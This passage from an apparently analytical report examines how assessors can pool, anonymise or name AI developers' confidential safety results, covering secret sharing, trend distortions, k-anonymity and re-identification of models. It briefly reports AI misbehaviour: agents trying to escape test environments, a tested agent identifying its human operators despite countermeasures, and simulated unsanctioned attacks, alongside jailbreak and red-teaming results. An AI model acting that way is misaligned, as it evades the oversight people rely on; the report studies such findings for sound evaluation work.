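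This exclusion mattered in practice for SCRAM. Its creators acknowledged that a larger sample would make the totals less likely to reveal the size of a single incident. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), an MIT thesis supervised by members of the team, treated the published totals as constraints on the companies' hidden figures and used linear programming to find the values those constraints allowed. The totals revealed sensitive information about individual companies even though the encryption had worked as intended.

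Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two others. One turns each whole number into yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers. The other groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. Both make the published data less precise.

Repeating a calculation increases the risk of revealing individual figures. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) studies how much an observer can learn about one person's pay from an average salary, and how much more from several averages over overlapping groups. Annual reports on the same few AI developers would carry this risk.

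MPC also makes it harder to apply the suppression rules that statistical offices use. In the earlier example of five developers with 200 incidents, the two largest supplied 90% of the total. An assessor that received only the total could not know this, and might publish a figure it would otherwise have withheld. The software would have to run the check on the hidden inputs and release the total only if the total passed. More general MPC systems can do this, but simple secret sharing is designed for addition.

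An assessor could also calculate an index of concentration first and use it to decide whether the total is safe to publish, although the index would itself reveal something about the largest contributors. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed using secret sharing to calculate a similar index for a financial market, along with figures such as the total leverage of hedge funds.

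### False, mistaken and incomparable inputs

Secret sharing gives the correct sum of whatever numbers the contributors enter. If H entered 40 instead of 4, by mistake or on purpose, the three firms would get a total of 59, and none of the shares would look unusual.

Ordinary mistakes have already caused problems. One of SCRAM's seven companies formatted its data wrongly, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022). In 2018 Boston University adapted its pay-gap software for nine companies that wanted to measure their spending with local minority-owned businesses. Lapets and colleagues write that recovering from an incorrect submission in such a system is difficult and often impossible. In that project, one company entered a number above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team managed to raise the limit without seeing anyone's data, but the error itself revealed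 that the company's figure was above 4.3 billion. (Readers could have inferred as much from public earnings reports.)

Contributors may also answer honestly but mean different things. All seven companies in the SCRAM test said they blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through such ports caused some of the largest losses. Perhaps some companies had blocked the ports on only part of their networks, or had let their defences lapse, but the pooled figures can't show which.

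A later survey that used SCRAM gave multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, an adoption score of 72 out of 100. An insurance survey put adoption at 24. Weitzner warns in the lecture that the two surveys used different methods and are not directly comparable. The gap could reflect different definitions, different respondents or organisations overrating themselves. An investigator would normally look at individual answers to find the cause, but MPC keeps those hidden.

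AI developers would need to agree in detail on what to count before submitting anything. For example, if one developer counted every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment and another counted only successful escapes, their total would mean very little. An assessor that saw the separate reports might notice the difference and ask about it.

Even an accurate total may not show why it rose or fell. The Boston pay gap narrowed partly because men's pay fell, and men's average performance pay dropped by 40% between 2023 and 2025. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said that the data could not show why men's wages had declined, and encouraged employers to investigate their own organisations. The council's director, Kim Borman, says that employers trust it to collect their data and "not point fingers at them". That arrangement works for a voluntary study of pay, but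 an AI assessor that learns of a rise in serious incidents needs to know which developer had them and to read its logs.

MPC therefore adds little for an assessor that already has access to developers' files. It could be more useful when developers refuse to give their figures to any outsider, or when several national institutes hold confidential results that their agreements forbid them to share with each other.

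### Checking hidden inputs

Two other technologies could help establish that hidden inputs are true. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter its data. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A developer and an assessor could agree on a program that counts incidents directly from the developer's logs, so that no employee types in the number. The assessor would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's resistance to attack.

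A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its incident log each month and later prove that the fingerprinted log contains exactly 12 serious incidents, without showing any entries. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the log.

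Neither technology can show that the log was complete. If staff never recorded an incident, the enclave would still count the other entries correctly, and the proof would still be valid.

Auditors are still some way from that kind of certainty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend funding research and early pilots. An assessor in 2026 should not rely on enclaves or proofs alone to establish that a developer's figures are true.

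A more practical option is to have auditors check the records before the calculation. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Such a team could confirm a developer's incident count before the developer split it into shares. If each developer used a different auditor, no outsider would need to see more than one developer's figure.

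## How a pooled figure can hide a trend or a weak developer

An average can mislead even if every contributor's figure is accurate. It may fall while every existing developer's score rises, because lower-scoring developers joined the pool. It can also look good when one developer's safeguards are very weak.

### How new members can reverse a trend

Suppose three developers take a test of dangerous capabilities, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. In year 1 they score 40, 40 and 10, a mean of 30. In year 2 each scores 10 points higher, but two new developers join the pool and score 5 each, so the mean falls to 26. An assessor that published only the two means would report a fall, although all three original developers now have more dangerous models.

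The assessor can explain the fall by looking at the three continuing developers separately. Their mean rose by 10, from 30 to 40. Adding the newcomers then lowered the year 2 mean by 14, from 40 to 26, which leaves a net fall of 4.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, give a general formula for such cases, which they developed to study the productivity of manufacturing firms. If every developer counts equally, it is:

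Change in the mean = (S₂ − S₁) + u(N₂ − S₂) + v(S₁ − L₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the continuing developers' means in years 1 and 2. N₂ is the newcomers' mean in year 2, and u is their share of that year's pool. L₁ is the year 1 mean of the developers that then left, and v is their share of that year's pool. In the example, nobody left and newcomers made up two fifths of the year 2 pool, so the change is (40 − 30) + 0.4 × (5 − 40) = 10 − 14 = −4.

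Older methods split the same change differently because they compare newcomers with an average for the whole pool. On these scores, one method attributes plus 6 to the continuing developers and minus 10 to the newcomers, while another attributes plus 5.2 and minus 9.2. Melitz and Polanec prefer their own split because its first term is the change readers would have seen if nobody had joined or left. Their split seems right here, since each continuing developer's score rose by 10.

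The example is close to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose the newcomers had scored 8 instead of 5, and the assessor had sorted the developers into strong and weak groups. The strong group's mean would have risen from 40 to 50 and the weak group's from 10 to 12. But the overall mean would have fallen from 30 to 27.2, because weak developers went from a third of the pool to three fifths.

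The lower mean correctly measures how capable the average developer's model is, but a government worried about the most dangerous models needs to know that the top score rose from 40 to 50.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. Because it names the companies, readers can check how much of a change in the average comes from companies joining or leaving the index, which they couldn't do with an anonymous pool.

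*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Six developers joined and two left, but this had little effect on the average. The eight developers scored both times improved by an average of 19 points, close to the overall rise of 21.

Changes in membership mattered much more the following year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40.69, a fall of about 17 points. Nine companies appeared in both editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Applied to the published scores, the formula attributes only about 6 points of the fall to these nine. The arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, accounts for about 8.5 points. The remaining 2.7 or so come from the departure of five developers that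 had averaged more than the nine that stayed.

Even the 6 points hide large differences. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

### When a developer withdraws before publication

A pooled average can rise when a weak developer withdraws, even if no one's safeguards improve. Suppose four developers' safeguards each resist expert attack for 300 minutes and a fifth developer's resist for 10, giving a mean of 242 minutes. If the fifth developer sees its result and withdraws, the mean rises to 300 and no longer reflects the result the public most needed.

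Something similar happened in Europe's 2011 bank stress test, which checked whether 91 banks could withstand a severe downturn. To pass, a bank had to keep a core tier 1 capital ratio (its own capital relative to its risk-weighted assets) of at least 5%. Thirteen German banks took part, but one, Helaba, would not let the European Banking Authority publish its data. The Bundesbank titled its official announcement *12 German participating banks pass EU-wide bank stress test* (2011).

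According to The Irish Times' *All 12 approved as Helaba withdraws*, Helaba pulled out after learning that it would fail. The authority had refused to count €1.92 billion of "silent participations", a kind of non-voting capital. BBC's *German bank Helaba 'to pull out of stress tests'* reports the bank's claims that its ratio was 6.8% with that capital included, and that the authority had agreed to accept it and then changed its mind. Helaba may have had a reasonable complaint about the definition, but under the rules applied to the other banks, 12 of 13 German banks passed, rather than 12 of 12.

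The Bundesbank did at least say that Helaba's data would be missing. If an assessor had pooled anonymous results, readers might never have learned that anyone had withdrawn. An assessor can prevent this by agreeing with developers, before testing starts, that nobody may leave the pool after seeing a result. If developers won't accept that, the assessor can publish how many were tested and how many later withdrew. But where the participants are publicly known, readers will probably work out who left and assume they did badly.

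Developers that refuse to take part also distort an average. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit reports. They scored six of the others from public information. The average score was 41, but it would have been 54 if they had counted only the seven that agreed. An assessor that depends on confidential evidence usually can't fill such gaps from public sources.

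### Matched panels, chain-linking, and reporting who joined or left

The simplest remedy is a matched panel, in which the assessor compares only the developers that took part in both years. In the first example, it would report a rise from 30 to 40. But if it also published the full year 2 mean of 26, readers could work out the newcomers' combined score. Five scores with a mean of 26 add up to 130, and three with a mean of 40 add up to 120, so the two newcomers scored 10 between them. Each could then subtract its own 5 to learn the other's score. If there were only one newcomer, any reader could calculate its score.

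A matched panel also shrinks as developers leave. Chain-linking avoids this by forming a new matched panel for each pair of years and adding up the changes. Suppose that in year 3 one of the developers with 50 points leaves, and the other four each gain 5 points, bringing their scores to 55, 25, 10 and 10.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone in the pool | 30 | 26 | 25 |
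| Chain-linked series | 30 | 40 | 45 |

The ordinary mean fell twice, although no developer's score ever fell. The chain-linked series correctly shows two rises, but its level is artificial. It gives 45 in year 3, when the developers' actual average is 25. It also leaves out newcomers' starting scores, so even a new developer with the most dangerous model in the world would not affect the series until its second result.

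Chain-linking reveals less than a matched panel if the assessor publishes only the changes, plus 10 and plus 5. But publishing the ordinary means as well would reveal the figure for the developer that left. The pool's total was 130 in year 2 and 100 in year 3. The four remaining developers gained 20 between them, so they had 80 in year 2, and the developer that left must have had the other 50.

The assessor could instead report entries and exits directly, for example by stating that continuing developers gained 10 points and newcomers lowered the mean by 14. Readers would then understand what happened, but they could also calculate that the newcomers averaged 5. To reveal less, the assessor could say only that two developers joined and none left. Readers would then know not to trust the trend, but not which way it is wrong. If only one developer joins, the assessor could wait until others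 have joined before including it, but this would leave a possibly dangerous model out of the figures in the meantime.

Such reporting is much safer when the population is large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics*, which covers private employers in the US, lists business births and deaths among its key measures.

The choice of method can change the measured trend considerably. On the transparency index, the ordinary average rose by about 4 points between 2023 and 2025. Chain-linking gives a rise of about 13, because companies that stayed in the index from one edition to the next gained 19 points and then lost 6. The six companies scored in all three editions gained about 7 on average. All three calculations are correct, so an assessor that publishes only one should explain what it measures, and should choose the method before seeing the results.

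### How the US payroll survey handles new and closed firms

The US payroll survey uses matched panels and chain-linking every month. Its matched sample consists of all the sampled workplaces that reported data for both the current month and the previous one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the percentage change in this sample's employment and applies it to the previous estimate for the industry. If that estimate was 1,000,000 jobs and employment in the matched sample rose by 0.5%, from 200,000 to 201,000, the new estimate would be 1,005,000, before any adjustment for businesses that opened or closed.

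That adjustment is necessary because the survey can't collect data from new firms until they are at least a year old, and firms that have closed rarely respond. The Bureau of Labor Statistics traditionally began by leaving workplaces with no remaining employees out of the matched sample. In effect, this kept their lost jobs in the estimate to stand in for jobs at new firms that the survey did not yet cover. A statistical model based on several years of tax records then forecast the remaining difference between the two. The bureau has since begun to use some reports of employment falling to zero or returning from zero, because openings and closures do not fully offset each other.

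For hours and earnings, the bureau also tries to keep a chain-linked series from drifting too far from actual levels. Before adding the latest change, it usually averages the previous month's estimate, weighted at 90%, with the matched sample's average for that same month, weighted at 10%. In the dangerous-capability test example, the year 2 estimate was 40 and the four remaining developers averaged 20 that year. The starting point would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38, and adding the rise of 5 would give 43 instead of 45.

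An AI assessor covers too few developers to forecast entries and exits statistically. But it may be able to test a newcomer's older models, whereas the bureau can't survey a firm before it exists. If the two newcomers had models in year 1 that would have scored 2 each, the mean for all five developers that year was 18.8, and the assessor could truthfully report a rise to 26.

### Which summary figure shows a laggard

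Even if the same developers stay in the pool, a pooled figure can hide a weak one. In the safeguards example, one of the five models' safeguards fail after 10 minutes, although the mean is 242 minutes and the median is 300. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose which model to attack, so they may need only 10 minutes rather than the hours suggested by the mean and median.

| Figure | Value | What it tells readers | What it reveals about one developer |
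|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 242 minutes | The overall level, but not whether one developer is far behind | Little by itself, though each contributor can calculate the others' total |
| Median | 300 minutes | The middle result, however weak the worst one is | The exact time of the developer in the middle |
| Minimum | 10 minutes | How soon the weakest safeguards fail | The weakest developer's exact time |
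| Maximum | 300 minutes | What the best developer has achieved | The strongest developer's exact time, and an upper limit for the rest |
| Spread (maximum minus minimum) | 290 minutes | How far apart the developers are | The weakest developer's exact time, if the maximum is also public |
| Number below a floor of 60 minutes | 1 of 5 | Whether anyone falls short, but not by how much | That one unnamed developer falls short |

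Figures that look harmless separately can together reveal individual developers' results. Suppose the assessor publishes the mean, median and maximum of the five times. Because the median and maximum are both 300 minutes, the top three times must all be 300. The mean is 242, so the five times add up to 1,210. The other two therefore add up to 310, and the weakest developer's time must be between 10 and 155 minutes. If the assessor also publishes the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as 116, only one set of times fits: four of 300 and one of 10. An assessor therefore has to test all the figures it plans to publish together, as it would with the totals in a table.

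For safeguards, publishing the number of developers below a floor is probably the best compromise. Readers learn that a developer is lagging, but not its exact time. However, the number would not change if that developer improved from 10 minutes to 50 and stayed below the floor, or if its safeguards got worse. The floor also has to be high enough to catch weak safeguards.

For dangerous capabilities, the maximum matters more, since one very capable model can be enough to cause harm. Weak safeguards are less worrying on a model that can't help an attacker much, so an assessor could count only the models above a certain level of capability. But this would leave fewer developers in the pool.

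A pooled average also depends on how the developers are weighted. If the developer with 10-minute safeguards had half of all users and the other four shared the rest, the average weighted by users would be 155 minutes, compared with a simple mean of 242. Weighting also affected the German stress-test results. Under stress, the 12 banks had a simple average capital ratio of 7.5%, but their combined capital was only 6.8% of their combined risk-weighted assets. Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank held about half of those assets, and both had below-average ratios. The simple average fell by 3.8 percentage points from its level before the test, but it would have fallen by only about 2.5 points without HRE, a smaller bank whose ratio dropped from 28.4% to 10%.

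Published findings on AI safeguards show how an encouraging comparison can draw attention away from a weak model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, from minutes to several hours. Both add that protection varies, between models or between companies, and that testers found weaknesses in every system. But neither summary gives the time it took to jailbreak the weakest current model. A minister would learn more from that figure about what attackers can do today, although publishing it might encourage attackers to look for the model. Leaving a weak developer unnamed may also reduce its incentive to improve.

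### When the test changes

Assessors have to replace test questions as models learn to answer them, and doing so can also create a false trend. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, and the assessor replaces five of those eight with harder ones. Next year's model correctly answers all five remaining old questions, including the two the first model got wrong, but only one of the new ones. The score falls from 80% to 60%, although the newer model is more capable.

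The transparency index changed most of its questions in 2025. Only nine of its 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from older ones. Some became stricter: a company could previously earn a point for a very general description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also had to prepare the reports for Anthropic and Mistral in 2025, whereas all nine companies scored in both years had prepared their own in 2024. Reports prepared by the researchers scored around half as much as those prepared by companies, partly because companies can disclose facts that outsiders can't find.

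The average fall of 6 points among continuing companies is therefore weak evidence that they became less open. Direct comparisons of what the same company disclosed in different years are more convincing. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

An assessor that changes tests can keep the trend comparable by running both tests on the same models for one year. If those models score 85% on the old test and 40% on the new one, readers know that the 45-point drop comes from the change of test. Both averages cover the same developers, so nobody can isolate a contributor by subtracting one from the other. Running both tests takes more time, and the method works less well if the old questions have leaked into training data or if most models already answer them all.

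### Lines that show the best result so far

Some charts, including the AI Security Institute's, show the highest score that any model has reached up to each date, so the line can never fall. If four successive models score 20, 45, 30 and 25, the line shows 20, 45, 45 and 45. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities if the record-holding model remains available, since weaker models released later don't remove the danger. If the developer withdraws that model, the line overstates what people can use.

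The line may also rise just because the assessor tests more models. If scores were spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, the best of three would average 75 and the best of nine would average 90, even if the models weren't improving. One developer might also set every record while the others make no progress, and the line would look the same as if the whole industry were improving.

A record line, which shows the best result so far, is the wrong measure for safeguards because attackers can avoid the best-protected model. A line for the weakest model currently available would be more useful, but it would publish one developer's exact result at every step. Plotting all the results as unlabelled points would show both extremes and any declines. But each point would need a date, which readers could compare with developers' public release announcements to work out whose result it was.

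## Leaving out developers' names, and how readers can work them out

An anonymized report can show the individual results that pooling hides. Readers can see that one model's safeguards failed within minutes while another's held for hours, but not who made either model. However, they can still identify a developer by matching other details in the report, such as a release date or a benchmark score, with public facts. Statisticians call such harmless-looking details quasi-identifiers, and they call the matching re-identification.

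The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results both with and without names, sometimes within weeks of each other.

### Five models under colour names

In May 2024 AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five models from major developers, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI (2024) said that it had anonymised the models but did not explain why. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes a general policy of publishing a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. AISI also had an interest in staying on good terms with developers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised AISI's arrangement because it could get access to models only if companies agreed. Keeping developers'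 goodwill is a plausible motive for anonymity, though a weaker one here because the five models were already public.

The results were informative even without names. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. Green also answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any jailbreak. When AISI used simple attacks, all four models in that test complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

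Because AISI used the same colours throughout, readers could combine these findings and see, for example, that the model most willing to answer harmful questions was not among the most capable. But the consistent colours also let anyone trying to identify a model match a whole profile instead of a single score. AISI sent each developer detailed findings on its own model, so each could probably recognise its own colour, leaving one fewer candidate for the others.

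Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI's *Fourth progress report* gave readers another clue by stating that the tests took place in April 2024 on publicly available models.

AISI took 95 of its hacking problems from two public student competitions and some of its harmful questions from a public benchmark, so a reader could also have run these on every likely model and looked for the scores closest to AISI's. Differences in prompts and tools would have made the match less exact, and several models might have scored about the same. Still, when the tests and models are both public, changing the labels can't prevent readers from trying to identify developers this way.

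### What the *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed without names

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on research on more than 30 systems but did not attach a developer's name to any result. It used labels such as "Model A" and "Provider 1" to tell models or companies apart when needed. This time the institute explained that it wanted to illustrate high-level trends, not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers.

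AISI compared two recent frontier models from different, unnamed developers by measuring how long an expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. One model took 30 minutes and the other roughly ten times as long. A government can learn from this that much stronger protection was already achievable, and that at least one frontier developer had not achieved it.

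AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to give the most advanced ones. That is a criticism of particular companies' decisions, although AISI didn't name the companies.

### When AISI does name models

AISI was naming models before 2026. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 26 November 2025, about three weeks before the Trends Report, AISI described alignment tests of three Claude models.

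Evaluations that named the model became more frequent in 2026. They covered the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, and GPT-6 Astra's tendency to carry out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called Mythos Preview a step up over previous frontier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges and took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

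This explains why AISI thought the result important, but AISI seems never to have published a rule for when it names a model. It may have named this one because anonymity is of little use in a report on a single model. If AISI had described an unnamed new model with exceptional hacking skills in April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most readers would have guessed which one it meant.

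A distinction between single-model evaluations and comparisons would also fit the reason AISI gave in the Trends Report, but its later practice is less tidy. In July 2026 it reported with the US centre that Kimi K3 trailed leading American closed models on hacking. It also found that two other named open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so an assessor doesn't need the developer's permission to test one.)

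### Counting the candidates with k-anonymity

K-anonymity is the standard measure of how well anonymization hides someone. A data set is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. If k is 5, a reader who knows all of someone's quasi-identifiers still has at least five records to choose from. If k is 1, at least one record has a unique combination.

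To apply this to AI models, suppose four developers, J, K, L and M, each release a frontier model in the same quarter. The following facts are public:

| Developer | Release date | Type | Weights | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4 April | Reasoning | Closed | 78% |
| K | 19 May | Reasoning | Closed | 71% |
| L | 2 June | Reasoning | Open | 69% |
| M | 20 June | Non-reasoning | Closed | 62% |

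An assessor now publishes a confidential safety result for each model, without names. If the assessor gives only the quarter of release, every result has four candidates and k is 4. If it also marks which models are reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step), M's result is the only one without the mark. The other three results still have three candidates each, but k falls to 1 because it is the size of the smallest group. If the assessor marks open-weight models too, readers can also identify L's result, and the results for J and K have two candidates each. Adding benchmark scores lets readers identify all four.

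An assessor should count the developers whose models match a description, instead of the models themselves. If J and K were the same company, two models would still match "closed, reasoning", but readers would know who made both.

A group of two developers is also too small if one of them reads the report. J knows its own result, so it can tell that the other belongs to K. An assessor therefore needs at least three developers in every group, for much the same reason that statistical offices require three contributors to a total. Even a large group gives no protection if all its results are the same, because readers then know every member's result.

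Uncertainty about who took part adds some protection. The Trends Report doesn't list the 30-odd systems, and AISI warned that it might not include all recent models, so a reader who finds only one matching model can't be certain that AISI tested it. But the named evaluations confirm that AISI tested certain models, and there are so few frontier developers that readers can safely assume most of the large ones are included.

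### Clues in the charts

Many of the Trends Report's charts plot models by release date. AISI used each model's initial release date even when it had tested a later version, so each point's position matches the date of a public announcement. On a chart 15 centimetres wide that covers four years, one millimetre represents about ten days. Few companies release frontier models, so a ten-day window will often contain only one or two candidates.

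The chart markers further narrow down who could have developed a model. One chart separates reasoning models from others, and the chart on self-replication also separates open-weight models from closed ones. Very few developers had reasoning models at first, so that marker reveals much more about who made the early ones than the recent ones. Open-weight models at the frontier come from a limited number of companies.

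Readers can also use release dates to match a model across charts. AISI included these dates in its charts of hacking, chemistry and autonomy results. Points with the same date in several charts probably belong to the same model, so a reader can collect that model's results as if AISI had given it a permanent label.

The text around a chart can also help an intruder identify developers. AISI described Models A and B, the pair with a 40-fold difference in safeguards, as leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. A reader could list the leading models of those years and keep only the pairs released six months apart. Just before this comparison, AISI named two companies' safeguards as examples of recent progress. Readers may take this as a clue to who made the models, although it doesn't establish that. Anonymity can also harm a company that readers wrongly identify, because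 it may be able to clear itself only by publishing its own confidential result.

The tenfold comparison between two providers reveals much less about who the developers are. AISI described both models only as recent and frontier, which leaves outsiders with a fairly long list of candidates. A developer that knew how long its own safeguards had lasted might recognise itself, and would then learn how a competitor's had performed.

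### A companion paper that names the models

One chart in the Trends Report plots the GPQA scores of models from Providers A to F against the average success rate of attacks on each model. GPQA is a public benchmark of difficult science questions. AISI used the chart to argue that more capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success.

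The attacks came from a public competition, and AISI referred readers to the paper about it for the method and further results. That paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), names the models. The competition used 22, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The paper reports attack success rates for individual models by name and compares models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attack.

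A reader could therefore try to identify Providers A to F by looking up both coordinates of each point. The match might be imperfect, because AISI's chart covers six providers instead of eight and may use a different selection of models or attacks, but the number of points for each provider would also help. Replacing names with letters probably gave the companies very little protection, but they probably lost little as a result, since similar findings were already public.

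The danger is greater if a report uses the same label for a company throughout. A reader who identified "Provider A" by matching one chart to public data would then know that company's results in every other chart. AISI did not state whether Model A in one chart is the same as Model A in another, so a reader who identified it in one would still be unsure about the others.

### Recognising a model from its writing

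Assessors often want to publish transcripts, because a model's words can show how it behaved better than a score can. But those words can also identify the model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two replies before they see which models wrote them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could identify the model behind a reply with more than 95% accuracy and use this to rig the votes.

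In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Differences between the models' writing were still detectable after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text.

Such classifiers need samples from every candidate model, so they are less likely to identify a model before its public release. Once it is released, anyone can collect samples and use them to classify the old transcript. Short excerpts are harder to classify than long ones.

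A model's pattern of failures may reveal its developer even if the model's outputs are withheld. In the red-teaming competition, models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. If an assessor published a table showing which of 100 known attacks had worked on an unnamed model, an intruder could try those attacks on public models and look for the one with the most similar results.

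Transcripts also contain plainer clues, such as dates, names of tools and a model's references to itself. AI agents can now search for these with little effort. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent was working from traces of an organisation rather than an anonymous report, but the task of piecing together scattered details is much the same.

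### Making re-identification harder

The simplest countermeasure is to publish coarser dates. In the example of the four developers, readers can identify all four from exact dates, only J and K from months, and none from quarters alone. But coarser dates also make the trend less accurate, especially when AI is improving quickly. If an assessor places every model in the middle of its quarter, some points move by up to a month and a half. In that time, a capability that doubles every eight months grows by about 14%, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about 25%.

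Benchmark scores can also be given in bands. With bands of ten percentage points, J and K would both be in the seventies and L and M in the sixties. But if the chart also marks open-weight models, readers can tell L from M again. An assessor has to check each combination of details, and may have to drop a detail that readers would find useful. The open-weight marker is useful, for example, because AISI found that an expert took 20 minutes to defeat an open-weight model's safeguards, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

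Another option is to reshuffle the labels, so that Model A in one chart becomes Model D in the next. This prevents readers from building a profile of each model, but they also can't tell whether the model with the weakest safeguards is the most capable one, which may be what a government most needs to know. To address this, the assessor can state how many highly capable models have weak safeguards, or publish a correlation without the individual points. Reshuffling achieves little, though, if exact release dates appear in every chart.

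The assessor can paraphrase transcripts to make the developer harder to identify. A model's style survives rewriting well, so a careful summary by a person is probably safer than an automatic paraphrase. With either, readers can't check the assessor's interpretation against the original words. This matters most when people disagree about what a model was trying to do, because a small change of wording can make a mistake look deliberate.

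Delaying publication can make it less harmful for readers to identify a model, although it doesn't make the model harder to identify. The red-teaming competition hid the models' names from participants, and several of the models were unreleased at the time. The organisers named models after the contest. An assessor could similarly promise to add names after a fixed period, giving developers time to fix weaknesses and eventually letting readers check the results.

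Delaying publication may leave the findings out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. If AISI had held back the first estimate for three months, it would have published a figure it no longer believed.

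An assessor can also undo earlier anonymity by naming a model later, even unintentionally. If it reports the named model's score on a test used in an old anonymous chart, readers can look for the same score in that chart. Before naming a model, the assessor therefore needs to check its earlier publications as well as the new one.

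## What publishing names changes: evidence from other industries

AISI has moved from unnamed results towards named ones. Naming a developer gives it more reason to fix a weakness, because its customers, staff and government will know whose weakness it is, but also more reason to keep the weakness from the assessor. Researchers have studied both effects in older industries, including chemicals, health care and aviation.

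### Why silence can look like a bad result

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that companies with good products will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. They assumed that each company knows the quality of its products and can prove it at no cost, and that customers draw sensible conclusions when a company says nothing.

Suppose five developers' safeguards score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test. Readers know the five scores but not who got which. If every developer stays silent, readers can only assume that each scored the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore look better if they publish. The remaining three then average 30, so the developer with 50 gains by publishing too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 also publishes. Readers now know that the last developer scored 10. Economists call this process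 unraveling.

Real companies often stay silent anyway. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association opposed a rule that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades, although the argument implies that all but the worst restaurants should have been happy to show them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why unraveling fails.

One reason is that publishing can create legal work or expose secrets. If that harms each developer as much as losing 15 points, the developer with 30 ends up with 15 by publishing. Readers would assume 20 if it stayed silent, so the two weakest developers don't publish.

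Another is that readers may not know whether a silent developer has a result at all. Suppose publishing is free again, but three more developers never took the test, and readers expect them to average 50. If the developers with 30 and 10 stay silent, readers will expect the five silent developers to average 38. The developer with 30 now looks better by staying silent than by publishing. An assessor can prevent this by publishing a list of everyone it tested.

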